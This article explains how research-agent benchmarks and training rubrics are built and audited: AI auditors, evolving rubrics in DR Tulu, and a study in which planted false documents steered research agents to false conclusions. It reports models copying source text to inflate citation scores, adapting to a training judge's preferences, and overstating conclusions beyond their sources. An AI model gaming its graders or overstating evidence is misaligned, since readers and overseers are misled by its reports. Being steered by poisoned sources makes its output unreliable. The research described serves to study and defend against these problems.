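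To save money, the researchers also plan to hold an audit only when a challenger beats the current benchmark on the hidden claims. The last version got 130 of 143 right, so a challenger would need at least 131. This rule keeps out weak graders, even though a weak grader can be right about a claim that everyone else got wrong.

### Agents that audit agents

Experts are scarce, so Huang and colleagues intend to use AI auditors for most future updates. In their tests, three agents each labeled the hidden claims alone, then audited one another. Auditing always made an agent's labels more accurate. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong agent auditing a weak one, which suggests that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did.

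That makes bad evidence a serious problem. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) placed false but credible-looking documents among the sources that research agents could find. A single document led the agents to adopt its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, compared with none when the document was absent. The researchers then had a second agent check each report claim by claim, using the same pool of sources. This reduced the number of reports that kept the false conclusion, but not to zero.

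If a challenger and an auditor both trust the same false document, the audit will put an error into the benchmark or leave one there. A narrow audit may be safer than a long research task, since all five models that Zhu and colleagues used as checkers had recognized every one of these documents as misleading when asked about it directly. But the researchers had discarded any document that a checker didn't recognize, so the result is little evidence that models would catch subtler falsehoods.

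### When nobody has the evidence

Referring a claim onward also can't settle it if nobody has done the necessary research. One report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The expert found recent reviews that praised it, but little systematic comparison with the alternatives, and labeled the claim inconclusive. More searching wouldn't have changed the label, because somebody would first have to run the comparison.

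Huang and colleagues say their graders can review existing literature but can't do new experiments or simulations. When the literature doesn't settle a claim, an auditor can at least keep the label "inconclusive" and explain what is missing. The benchmark's final scores lose this information because they merge inconclusive and contradicted claims.

### Grading criteria that grow during training

Developers who train research agents have a similar problem with rubrics, because they can't predict everything a good report might contain or every way a model might raise its score. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) addressed this by letting the rubric change as the model learned. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write long reports with citations.

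Before training, a program searched the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 used the results to write an initial set of criteria, which stayed in use throughout training. At each training step, the model wrote several reports on the same question. GPT-4.1 then compared the reports, including the searches behind them, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information found in one of the reports. Others penalized bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to get a better citation score.

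A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The reward was the weighted sum of these scores, divided by the total weight of the positive criteria. The program then dropped any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and kept a limited number of those that separated the reports most.

In a small demonstration, the researchers trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The original rubric did not cover this, but the evolving rubric gained a penalty for it, and such responses became less common.

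The search results also made the criteria more specific. Of the evolving criteria, 52% stated a concrete fact that the report should contain, compared with 22% of those a language model wrote from memory. A model with web search rated the facts in the evolving criteria as 100% correct, but it was instructed not to lower the score for facts it couldn't verify, so this figure shows only that it found no false ones.

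Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 53.9 after learning from worked examples and 65.6 after reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. The best earlier open model, Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 50.0, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9. Part of the 15.6-point lead over Tongyi comes from one benchmark that gives credit for citations, which Tongyi didn't provide. On the other three, the lead averages about 7 points.

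Most of the gain from reinforcement learning probably didn't depend on changing the rubric. When Shao and colleagues kept only the initial search-based criteria, average performance was at most 2 points lower, although the gap was still growing. They also found the versions with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside benchmarks, possibly because the model had adapted to its training judge's preferences.

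Unlike Audit-then-Score, this method has no auditor. If the model finds a false statement in a credible source, GPT-4.1 could turn it into a criterion and reward later reports for repeating it. Newer methods put some limits on how rubrics change. *MetaRubric* (2026), for example, revises criteria in response to the model's errors but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require.

A criterion that requires specific facts can also reward a report that overstates them. In tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, 59% to 69% of DR Tulu's main conclusions, depending on the question set, were materially stronger than its sources justified. Other systems had the same problem, so this doesn't show that the rubrics caused it. GPT-4.1 could add a penalty for overstatement, but the program would keep it only if some reports on a question overstated less than others.
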